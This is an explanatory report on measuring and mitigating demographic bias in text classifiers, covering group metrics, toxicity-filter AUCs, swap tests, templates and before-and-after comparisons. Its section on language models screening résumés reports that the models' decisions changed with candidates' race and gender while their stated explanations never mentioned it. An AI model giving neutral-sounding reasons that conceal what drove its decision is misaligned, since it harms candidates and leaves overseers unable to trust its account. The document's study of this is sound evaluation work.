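Two groups have only one difference to calculate, but five groups form ten pairs, so the tester has to decide which comparisons to make. Czarnowska and colleagues break a metric into a scoring function, which turns a set of examples into a score such as a TPR, and a comparison function, which turns the groups' scores into one number. They distinguish three kinds of comparison. A pairwise metric compares groups two at a time and averages the results. A background metric compares each group with a reference, such as the whole test set or a privileged group. A multi-group metric takes all the groups at once and calculates, for example, the range of their scores.

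These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 for people from each of four countries and 0.60 for people from a fifth, with the same number of people from each country.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest TPR minus lowest | 0.20 |
| Twice the standard deviation | 2 × 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Mean difference between pairs | Four of the ten pairs differ by 0.20 | 0.08 |
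| Mean difference from the overall TPR of 0.76 | One difference of 0.16 and four of 0.04 | 0.064 |

Twice the standard deviation may look like an odd choice, but it has a practical advantage. With two groups it equals the ordinary difference between their TPRs, so the same formula works for gender and for country. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use it to test classifiers that predict whether readers will find an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, helpful. For each class c they calculate

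Gap(c) = 2 × standard deviation of the TPRs for class c across groups

and then take the RMS of the gaps for "helpful" and "unhelpful". On questions about programming, the gap between answerers from five countries was 11.5 percentage points before any mitigation, averaged over three language models.

The standard deviation shrinks as groups with equal scores join the comparison. If nine countries had a TPR of 0.80 and one had 0.60, the gap by this formula would be 0.12 instead of 0.16, even though the tenth country would be no better off. The two averages in the table dilute a single group's disadvantage in the same way. Czarnowska and colleagues found this in a model that picks out place names in text. It handled the richest countries very differently from poorer ones, and tended to give their names a lower probability of being places. They recommend publishing each group's results whenever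 possible.

### One word for several formulas

Papers often report a "gap" or "GAP" without much explanation, and the word has at least four meanings in the work described so far. De-Arteaga and colleagues use it for a signed difference for one occupation. Shao and colleagues use "TPR-Gap" for a single unsigned number for a whole classifier. They cite De-Arteaga and colleagues for it, although that paper reports each occupation separately and never combines them into an RMS. Czarnowska and colleagues distinguish "TPR Gap", which ignores the sign, from "TPR Difference", which keeps it, and they put De-Arteaga and colleagues' "gender gap" under "TPR Difference".

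The fourth meaning has nothing to do with errors. In October 2026, Kher and colleagues published a comparison of 16 language models on Bias in Bios that reports a "TV gap", short for total variation distance. To calculate it, a tester finds the share of women and the share of men whom the model assigns to each occupation, adds up the absolute differences, and halves the total:

TV gap = ½ × Σ |P(Ŷ = k | women) − P(Ŷ = k | men)|, summed over all occupations k

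The result is 0 if the model's predictions have the same mix of occupations for both genders and 1 if the two mixes don't overlap at all. With only two possible predictions, it equals the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, which is zero under demographic parity. The CV screener that accepted 22.5% of women and 45% of men would have a TV gap of 0.225.

The tests used open models with 0.36 billion to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The prompts included no examples of correct answers. The table shows some of the results, plus those for a hypothetical model that always answers "professor".

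| Model | TV gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.5% | 74.6% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3% | 13.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| Always "professor" | 0% | 30.0% |

SmolLM2-1.7B has the smallest gap of the 16 models, but it is wrong about more than 70% of the biographies. The imaginary model, which ignores the text, has a smaller gap and higher accuracy. The other 15 models have gaps between 20.7% and 28.7%, and a model's gap has little relation to its accuracy.

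Even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the women and men in the dataset have different occupations. *TaCo* reports 62% accuracy for guessing gender from occupation alone. If the dataset had equal numbers of women and men, that accuracy would correspond to a TV distance of 24%, and the true figure is probably close to this because 46.1% of the people are women. Most of the models are therefore close to the gap that a perfect classifier would have. A gap of 24% should not be read as a measure of unfair treatment, although a model with that gap could still be biased, since it could make quite different mistakes about women and men.

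Kher and colleagues had a good reason to use demographic parity, which needs only the predictions and the group labels. They were testing a method for choosing between classifiers while cases arrive one at a time, when correct answers may come late. But the same weakness appears in their results on toxic comments, where they compared 56 older language models. Four of the models had a gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%. A model that always predicts "not toxic" would get the same two results, because 70.6% of the comments were not toxic.

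### Classifiers that output scores

Once a website has chosen a threshold for a toxicity filter's scores, a tester can calculate error rates as before. Dixon and colleagues did this for 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, give the formulas for the two resulting metrics, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

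FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all terms t

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|, summed over all terms t

FPR(t) is the false positive rate on comments that contain the term t, and FPR is the rate on the whole test set. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that the filter misses, or 1 minus the TPR. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments overall, 30% of those with "gay", 20% of those with "Muslim" and 8% of those with "straight". The FPED is the sum of the three terms' absolute differences from the overall rate, or 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32.

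The formulas add up the differences without dividing by the number of terms, so the total grows with the list. If each of 50 terms were only two percentage points away from the overall rate, the FPED would be 1.0. Results for different lists of terms are therefore not comparable, but dividing by the number of terms solves this problem. Czarnowska and colleagues note that many studies have relied on these two metrics alone. Calculating both is also important. When Czarnowska and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier on sentences about different genders, the FNED showed a clear bias in sentences that used terms for "cis" people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth), while the FPED showed none.

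#### Measures that need no threshold

Both equality differences depend on the threshold, which varies between websites, so Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that describe the scores themselves. They started from the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

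They divide the comments into those that mention a group and all the others, which they call the background. This gives three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the filter is bad at telling them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives.
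- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives.

A small invented example shows how they work.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mentions the group | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.95 |

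Among comments that mention the group, both toxic ones outscore both harmless ones, so the Subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because in one of its four pairs, the harmless comment about the group (0.7) outscores the toxic background comment (0.6). No single threshold can therefore separate all the toxic comments from all the harmless ones. A website that sets the threshold at 0.55 to catch all the toxic comments will also flag a harmless comment about the group, a problem that the Subgroup AUC does not measure.

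These measures don't depend on the share of a group's comments that are toxic, which is useful in Civil Comments, where that share differs greatly between groups. An earlier measure by Dixon and colleagues, pinned AUC, mixed a group's comments with a sample of all comments. Borkan and colleagues dropped it because it depended on the share of the group's comments that were toxic.

The Average Equality Gap (AEG) looks for smaller shifts. It compares toxic comments about the group with toxic background comments (the positive AEG), or harmless with harmless (the negative AEG):

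AEG = ½ − P(a random background comment outscores a random comment about the group)

If neither tends to score higher, the probability is one half and the AEG is 0. If comments about the group always score higher, the AEG is +0.5, and if they always score lower, it is −0.5. Both AEGs in the small example are +0.5. Borkan and colleagues also define the AEG as an area between two curves and call the definitions equivalent, but the area formula gives the opposite sign. Their published results follow the formula above, so anyone writing code for the AEG should check the sign.

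The AEG measures how consistent a shift is, not its size. If every harmless background comment scored 0.10 and every harmless comment about the group scored 0.11, the negative AEG would be at its maximum of 0.5, though hardly any website would treat the two differently. An AEG of 0 is also limited evidence. Borkan and colleagues prove that the positive AEG is 0 when the TPRs are equal at every threshold, but an AEG of 0 guarantees equal TPRs at only one threshold between 0 and 1, which may not be the one a website uses.

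#### What each measure detects

Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on simulated scores with different kinds of bias.

| Scores for the group, compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
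| Toxic and harmless closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Same means, wider spread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Same means, so wide that toxic and harmless overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

None of the five measures detects bias when the group's scores have the same means as the background but a wider spread. Toxic and harmless comments stay apart, so the AUCs are perfect, and high and low scores balance out, so the AEGs are close to zero. Suppose harmless background comments score between 0.15 and 0.25, harmless comments about the group score between 0 and 0.4, and all toxic comments score above 0.6. A website that reviews everything above 0.3 would hold back some harmless comments about the group but no harmless background comments. The FPR gap at a threshold of 0.3 would reveal this problem, which is a good reason to calculate error rates at the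 real threshold even when the AUCs look fine.

Five measures for each of many groups make a large table, which Jigsaw reduced to one score for a public competition. The survey by Garg and colleagues gives the formula. A quarter of the score is the filter's overall AUC, and the other three quarters are averages of the Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs over the groups. Each average is a power mean, calculated by raising the values to a power p, averaging them and taking the p-th root. A negative p gives low values more weight. For AUCs of 0.57, 0.95 and 0.99, the ordinary mean is 0.84, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.69. Good results on other groups therefore can't easily offset a bad result on one, but the final score doesn't show which group had the bad result.

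### Two versions of the Perspective filter

Borkan and colleagues used their measures to compare two versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments. The first version, TOXICITY@1, had a known bias against comments containing words such as "gay". For the sixth version, TOXICITY@6, the developers followed Dixon and colleagues' method and added harmless text containing such words to the training data.

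The first test used the 77,000 artificial sentences. These are some of the results for single words.

| Word | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

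In version 1, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. The Subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so the model separated toxic from harmless sentences containing it but gave them all high scores. Version 6 removed most of the confusion between harmless sentences with the word and toxic sentences without it.

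The AEGs hardly improved, however. A value of 0.47 for "gay" means that a harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time. For "bisexual" and "black" the upward shift became more consistent, though it was too small to cause much confusion with toxic sentences. Testers would think the problem nearly solved if they used only the BPSN AUC, but almost unchanged if they used only the AEGs. The BPSN AUC reflects the harm here more closely, since a comment's author suffers when a website mistakes the comment for a toxic one. The AEGs would matter more to a website that reviews comments in order of score.

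The second test used real comments from Civil Comments and revealed more bias than the artificial sentences had. Both versions tended to give overly high scores to harmless comments about identity, especially comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. The bias was weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

Version 6 did better than version 1 on most measures for comments of under 100 characters, but the difference was much smaller when Borkan and colleagues included longer comments. They had expected this, because the developers had concentrated the extra training text on short comments, where the original imbalance was worst. Results for groups without added text, such as Black and Asian people, did not improve even in short comments. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other changes between the two versions may have had some effect. But the improvements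 appeared mostly where the developers had added text, which is fairly strong evidence that the added text caused them.

### Choosing which numbers to report

Czarnowska and colleagues advise against calculating every available metric. They suggest first choosing the comparison that fits the question, such as one group against the overall result, and then the error that does the most harm. A company that screens CVs probably does the most harm by overlooking qualified women, so the TPR matters most. For a filter that deletes comments, the FPR on harmless comments about a group may matter most.

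They also recommend using at least one metric based on decisions and one based on scores. Decisions determine what happens to people, but scores can reveal a difference too small to change any decision. Whichever summary testers prefer, publishing the rates for each group as well takes little extra work. For an occupation classifier, a table of 56 TPRs, two for each occupation, lets readers calculate the mean, RMS and maximum gaps and the worst-group accuracy.

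## Changing the gender, race or name in a text and comparing predictions

A TPR gap is measured across different people. If a classifier recognises a smaller share of female surgeons than of male ones, the women's biographies may differ from the men's in many ways besides the pronouns. A swap test removes those differences by comparing the model's predictions on two versions of the same text. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

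Outsiders can use this method on commercial products. In *Empirical Evaluation of Social Bias in Text Classification Systems*, Djennane, Kardkovacs and colleagues (2024) tested 11 widely used classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and three commercial sentiment models. They found statistically significant differences in scores between texts that differed only in gender, race or religion.

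### Running the test

The tester first lists the words that signal a group and chooses a replacement for each. Chen and colleagues swap "he" with "she", "himself" with "herself" and "mr" with "ms", and change "mrs" to "mr". Some words have two possible replacements, such as "her", which becomes "him" in "the hospital hired her" but "his" in "her patients". Chen and colleagues choose between them using a program that identifies each word's part of speech.

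The tester then runs the classifier on both versions and summarises the results. The simplest summary is the share of texts whose prediction changes. The alternative is to average the difference in score. Garg and colleagues, who swapped identity terms such as "gay" and "straight" in online comments, calculate this gap for a comment x:

Gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

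Here f(x) is the toxicity score. If a comment containing "gay" scores 0.30, and scores 0.10 with "straight" and 0.20 with "Jewish" in its place, its gap is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The result for a dataset is the average gap across its comments.

The formula ignores the sign, so it doesn't show which group gets the higher scores. A tester who wants to know that also needs the signed average.

### Swapping gender words in biographies

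De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a swap test on all 99,335 biographies in the Bias in Bios test set. They deleted first names and swapped the pronouns and titles.

| Classifier | Predictions that changed | Approximate number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 5,500 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 12,100 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 4,600 |

The original biographies still included first names, so some predictions may have changed because the name disappeared. Deleting the names from both versions would have isolated the effect of the pronouns and titles.

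These percentages count every change, including changes from one wrong occupation to another. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the people whom gender words had harmed by looking for biographies that the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the swap. Before the swap, it mistook some female rappers for models, some female surgeons for professors or physicians, and some male paralegals for attorneys.

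The highest figures are 14.7% for the rappers and 7.1% for the paralegals, but it isn't clear what they are percentages of. The paper defines them as percentages of the people whom the classifier recognised only after the swap. The figures for each occupation would then add up to 100%, but the published figures for men are too small for that. The 14.7% and 7.1% are more likely to be percentages of all the female rappers and all the male paralegals in the test set.

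De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that swapping the pronouns in a biography does not make it the biography of a person of the other gender. For example, "She lives with her husband and chairs a women's health charity" becomes "He lives with his husband and chairs a women's health charity." Few of the training biographies are likely to describe a man with a husband, and the sentence still contains "women's". A swap test measures only the effect of the words on the tester's list, so a classifier that passes may still rely on other signs of gender.

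### When the prediction ought to change

A swap test assumes that both versions deserve the same prediction, and sometimes they don't. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a good filter should give the first a higher score.

Changing the group mentioned in a comment can change the comment's correct label, and Garg and colleagues only partly solved this problem. They analysed harmless comments separately from toxic ones, because a swap is less likely to change the correct label of a harmless comment. They also used only comments of up to ten words, since longer ones are more likely to stop making sense after a swap. A swap can still change the correct label of a harmless comment, for example by turning "black power" into "white power".

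Their experiments also show that testing a repaired classifier only on the words used to repair it will make the repair look better than it is. An ordinary filter had an average gap of 0.140 on harmless comments. Replacing 35 identity terms with a single placeholder made the gap for those terms exactly zero, but for terms kept off the list the gap was 0.090, almost the same as the ordinary filter's 0.091. Another filter was penalised during training whenever a comment and its swapped version got different scores. Its gap was 0.002 for the terms used in training and 0.076 for the others.

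The gap can also be zero when both scores are bad. With the placeholder, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a website that deletes everything above 0.5 would delete both. The filter with the training penalty gave both sentences 0.14, which is much better, but the average gap is nearly the same for the two repairs.

However, the filter with the penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that the correct label depended on the group mentioned. The average TPR gap between identity terms rose from 0.082 to 0.112, although the average FPR gap fell from 0.084 to 0.041.

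### Sentence templates

A tester can write sentences with a blank and fill it with different names or groups, instead of editing real texts. This guarantees that every pair of sentences makes sense.

#### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) uses 8,640 sentences created from 11 templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, such as "I saw my mom in the market". Each sentence refers to the person by one of 20 phrases, such as "my mom" or "my dad", or by one of 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans.

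They used these sentences in a contest for programs that predict the strength of an emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty teams made 219 submissions without knowing what the extra test sentences were for. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores from each submission. For race, they compared 144 pairs of average scores, with one average in each pair for the African American names and one for the European American names. The table shows how many submissions gave significantly higher scores to one group.

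| Emotion | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive feeling overall | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

A significant gender difference appeared in 76% of the submissions and a significant race difference in 85%. Most submissions predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names, and more joy for sentences with European American names.

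The differences were small, however. They averaged no more than 0.03 in submissions with a significant difference, although a single pair could differ by as much as 0.34. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that a significance test estimates how likely a difference is to arise by chance, not how large it is.

The anger results show that a significance test can mislead. In the 12 submissions with no significant gender difference, most of which did poorly in the contest, swapping the gender typically changed a score by about 0.04. In the submissions with a significant difference, it changed a score by less than 0.02. The larger changes had no consistent direction, so they cancelled out. A tester should therefore report the average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, alongside any significance test.

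#### Identity terms in toxic and harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with about 50 identity terms. Some templates are harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and others are toxic, such as "I hate all ___". Half of the 77,000 resulting sentences are toxic. Because each sentence is correctly labeled as toxic or not, a tester can calculate error rates for each term. Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in error rates must come from the terms.

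Dixon and colleagues used the sentences to test their repair, which added Wikipedia passages to the training data. They trained three versions of the filter ten times each: the original, the repaired one, and one with the same number of randomly chosen passages. The false positive equality difference, summed over the terms, was 74.13 for the original, 52.94 for the repaired filter and 77.72 with the random passages. The improvement therefore came from the choice of passages and not from the extra text alone.

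Each of the 50 terms can add at most 1 to a filter's total, so the published totals, which are above 50, probably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the repair and 11 after it.

#### How far to trust templates

Template sentences are short and express their meaning openly, while real comments are often long, indirect or sarcastic. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on both kinds of text and found more bias with the real comments.

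The wording of a template also affects measured bias. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning and measured bias again on four tasks. Measured bias fell by as much as 81% and rose by as much as 162%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models. A result from a handful of templates may therefore reflect their wording more than the classifier's behavior. Testers can check for this by rewriting each template in several ways and reporting the range of results.

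### The statistical gap and the causal gap

Chen and colleagues put error rates and swap tests on the same scale. Their statistical gap for a class y is the ordinary TPR gap. Their causal gap is the difference in TPR when the tester changes the gender words:

Statistical gap = P(Ŷ = y | A = woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | A = man, Y = y)

Causal gap = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = woman), Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | do(A = man), Y = y)

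The "do" means the tester makes every text use female words, or every text use male words, regardless of the gender of the person described. Suppose a test set has biographies of 100 female and 100 male surgeons, and the classifier recognises 60 of the women and 75 of the men as surgeons. The statistical gap is −15 percentage points. The classifier recognises 133 of the 200 surgeons (66.5%) when all the biographies use female words, and 137 (68.5%) when they all use male words. The causal gap is only −2 points, so most of the statistical gap comes from other differences between the women's and men's biographies.

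Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bias in Bios. They further trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, to predict occupations. For nearly all occupations, the causal gap was closer to zero than the statistical gap.

They also list seven occupations in which the two gaps have opposite signs. For pastors, the statistical gap was +1.3 points and the causal gap was −8.8. Female words made the classifier less likely to recognise a pastor, yet it recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones. Something else in the women's biographies must have offset the effect of the pronouns.

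A classifier can have a statistical gap even when it has no causal gap. Chen and colleagues showed this with a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight. They set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero, which necessarily removed the causal gap in every occupation, but most occupations still had a statistical gap.

#### Whether reducing one gap reduces the other

Chen and colleagues compared methods for reducing each gap. Counterfactual data augmentation targets the causal gap by adding a copy of every training text with the gender words swapped. Reweighting targets the statistical gap by changing how much each training example counts, depending on how common its combination of class and gender is. The table gives the results for BERT on the biographies, with RMS gaps in percentage points.

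| Training | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Swapped copies added | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Both | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

Adding swapped copies cut the causal gap by about 90% but the statistical gap by only 13%, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Reweighting reduced both gaps substantially. Combining the two methods reduced each gap roughly as much as the better method did alone, with no loss of accuracy.

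The results on toxic comments were less encouraging. The next table shows the TPR gaps in percentage points, where a positive number means the filter catches a larger share of the toxic comments about women.

| Training | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| Swapped copies added | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Reweighting | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Both | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Here reweighting doubled the causal gap and reversed the statistical gap without making it much smaller. These numbers are quite uncertain, because the test set has only about 600 toxic comments and the results varied between training runs. But in both datasets, the swapped copies nearly removed the causal gap and barely changed the statistical one. Garg and colleagues' training penalty also improved swap results, but it made TPR gaps worse. Repairing a classifier with swapped text therefore can't be relied on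 to equalize error rates, which need to be measured separately.

### Language models that screen résumés

An employer can use a language model to screen résumés for interviews. The employer has no fixed set of training labels to rebalance, so the usual way to reduce bias is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether these instructions work.

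One study used 111 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one different names and pronouns, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". The model answered yes or no to interviewing each candidate, and the measure of bias was the difference between two groups' interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One of these forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

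#### What realistic details changed

In a simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work, with gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points.

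Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but they were about the same size after those statements were deleted.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give a short explanation before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

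Part of the increase may come from the models accepting fewer candidates. In the simple test, the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95.2%, so even if every rejected candidate had been White, its race gap would have been less than 10 points. With the realistic details, the four models accepted between 40% and 83%, which leaves more borderline candidates whose name could change the decision. The simple test may therefore have missed an existing bias, and a tester should report the acceptance rate along with the gap.

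The commercial models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no race gap in OpenAI's models by 2026. But adding a few details could create an 11-point gap in a model that had seemed fair, so an employer should run the swap test with its own prompt, job description and acceptance rate.

#### Biased decisions with neutral explanations

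Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her skills from government work were transferable. The stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, included that his experience was mainly in government.

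Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took names off the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

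#### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model computes as it reads. They collected these vectors for artificial texts about Black and White people and subtracted one group's average from the other's. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u along which the model's vectors differ by race. They then changed every vector v as follows:

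v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the vector's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about White people averaged 4 and texts about Black people averaged 2, the edit would move every vector to position 3 along the direction and change nothing else. They did the same for gender, at every word and in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1 point, even where the instructions had failed. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the artificial texts contained no college names. This supports the idea that the models had inferred race from the college.

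As a side effect, the edit lowered Mistral Small's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. The share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic test also rose from 53.5% to 67%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, can't fully explain this rise. Raising one group's interview rate to match the other's would increase the overall rate by only half the gap, or about 6 points for a gap of 12, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient towards candidates in general.

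The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four downloadable models. Employers that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't apply it. The study also covered only two races, two genders and one type of job, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

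## Comparing a classifier before and after bias mitigation

To find out what a mitigation method does, a tester measures a classifier without it and then with it. The comparison is informative only if nothing else changes in between. A careful test has five steps:

1. Start both versions from the same model, and use the same training, validation and test data.
2. Run the mitigation method at several strengths.
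3. Choose one strength on the validation data, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Report accuracy and the gap together on the test data, preferably for every strength.
5. Report the TPR for each group before and after, not only the difference.

### Why the starting point matters

Four studies have applied INLP (iterative null-space projection) to Bias in Bios. INLP repeatedly removes from the representations whatever a simple probe uses to predict gender. All four studies used the language model BERT, but in different ways. *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT, adjusting the model itself for the occupation task. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) left BERT unchanged and trained only the parts that come after it. The other two studies are *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation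 Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) and a benchmark that Han and colleagues ran with their FairLib library.

| Study | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | Gap before | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 81.1% | 74.3% | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 79.9% | 78.1% | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| Han and colleagues (FairLib) | 82.3% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Panda and colleagues | 86.0% | 85.0% | 14.5 | 11.3 |

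INLP lowers accuracy by almost seven points in one study and not at all in another. A new method with 80% accuracy would look good beside the first row and poor beside the last, so a tester can't compare a "before" figure from one paper with an "after" figure from another.

Even the gaps may not be strictly comparable. Three of the studies report the root-mean-square (RMS) gap, but the FairLib paper doesn't state how it averages over occupations, although the same team uses the RMS elsewhere. The paper reports a fairness score, which is 100 minus the gap.

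The starting point can also change within a single study. Zhu and colleagues mention BERT only in connection with INLP, so their unmitigated classifier may have used a different representation. If it did, some of the change in their row comes from switching to BERT.

### Choosing how strongly to intervene

Most mitigation methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy they give up for a smaller gap. For INLP, it is the number of rounds of removal. If a tester tries twenty settings and reports the one with the best test result, that result is partly due to chance, and the classifier will probably do worse on new texts. Choosing the setting on the validation data avoids this.

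The rule for choosing has to take both accuracy and the gap into account. One option is to take the smallest gap among the settings that keep accuracy above a chosen minimum. FairLib's default is the distance to the optimal point (DTO), which measures how far a classifier is from perfect accuracy and no gap:

DTO = √((1 − accuracy)² + gap²)

On the biographies, the ordinary classifier has an accuracy of 0.823 and a gap of 0.149, so its DTO is 0.232. A lower DTO is better. The formula weights accuracy and the gap equally, which may not suit every use. A classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 10 points has the same DTO as one with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20.

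The older methods in a comparison need as much tuning as the new one. When Han and colleagues retuned eight published methods, five did better than in their original papers. INLP's DTO on the biographies improved by 9.2 points (on a scale of 0 to 100). After retuning, the best and worst of the eight methods differed by only 5.1 points, so retuning INLP helped more than switching to another method would have.

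Judging a method by a single setting can also be misleading. EO-CLA, one of the eight, is designed to equalise the training error of the groups within each class. It ranked seventh by DTO on the biographies at its selected setting. But when Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against fairness for many settings, they concluded that it could be the best choice, because it reached a much smaller gap than the others at a comparable accuracy. Such a plot usually shows only the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. A reader can then pick the accuracy they need and see which method has the smallest gap at that level.

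### Scrubbing and its limits

Scrubbing requires few resources, and the only thing to tune is the list of words to delete. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it reduced the gaps on Bias in Bios with little change in accuracy. Three later studies quantified the effect, including *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022).

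| Study | Encoder | Accuracy | Gap | Average used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost and colleagues | Word embeddings and a recurrent network | 81.8% → 80.4% | 9.1 → 7.0 | Mean |
| Gupta and colleagues | DistilGPT-2, a small language model | 81.3% → 81.5% | 9.8 → 6.6 | Mean |
| Panda and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT | 86.0% → 85.9% | 14.5 → 10.3 | RMS |

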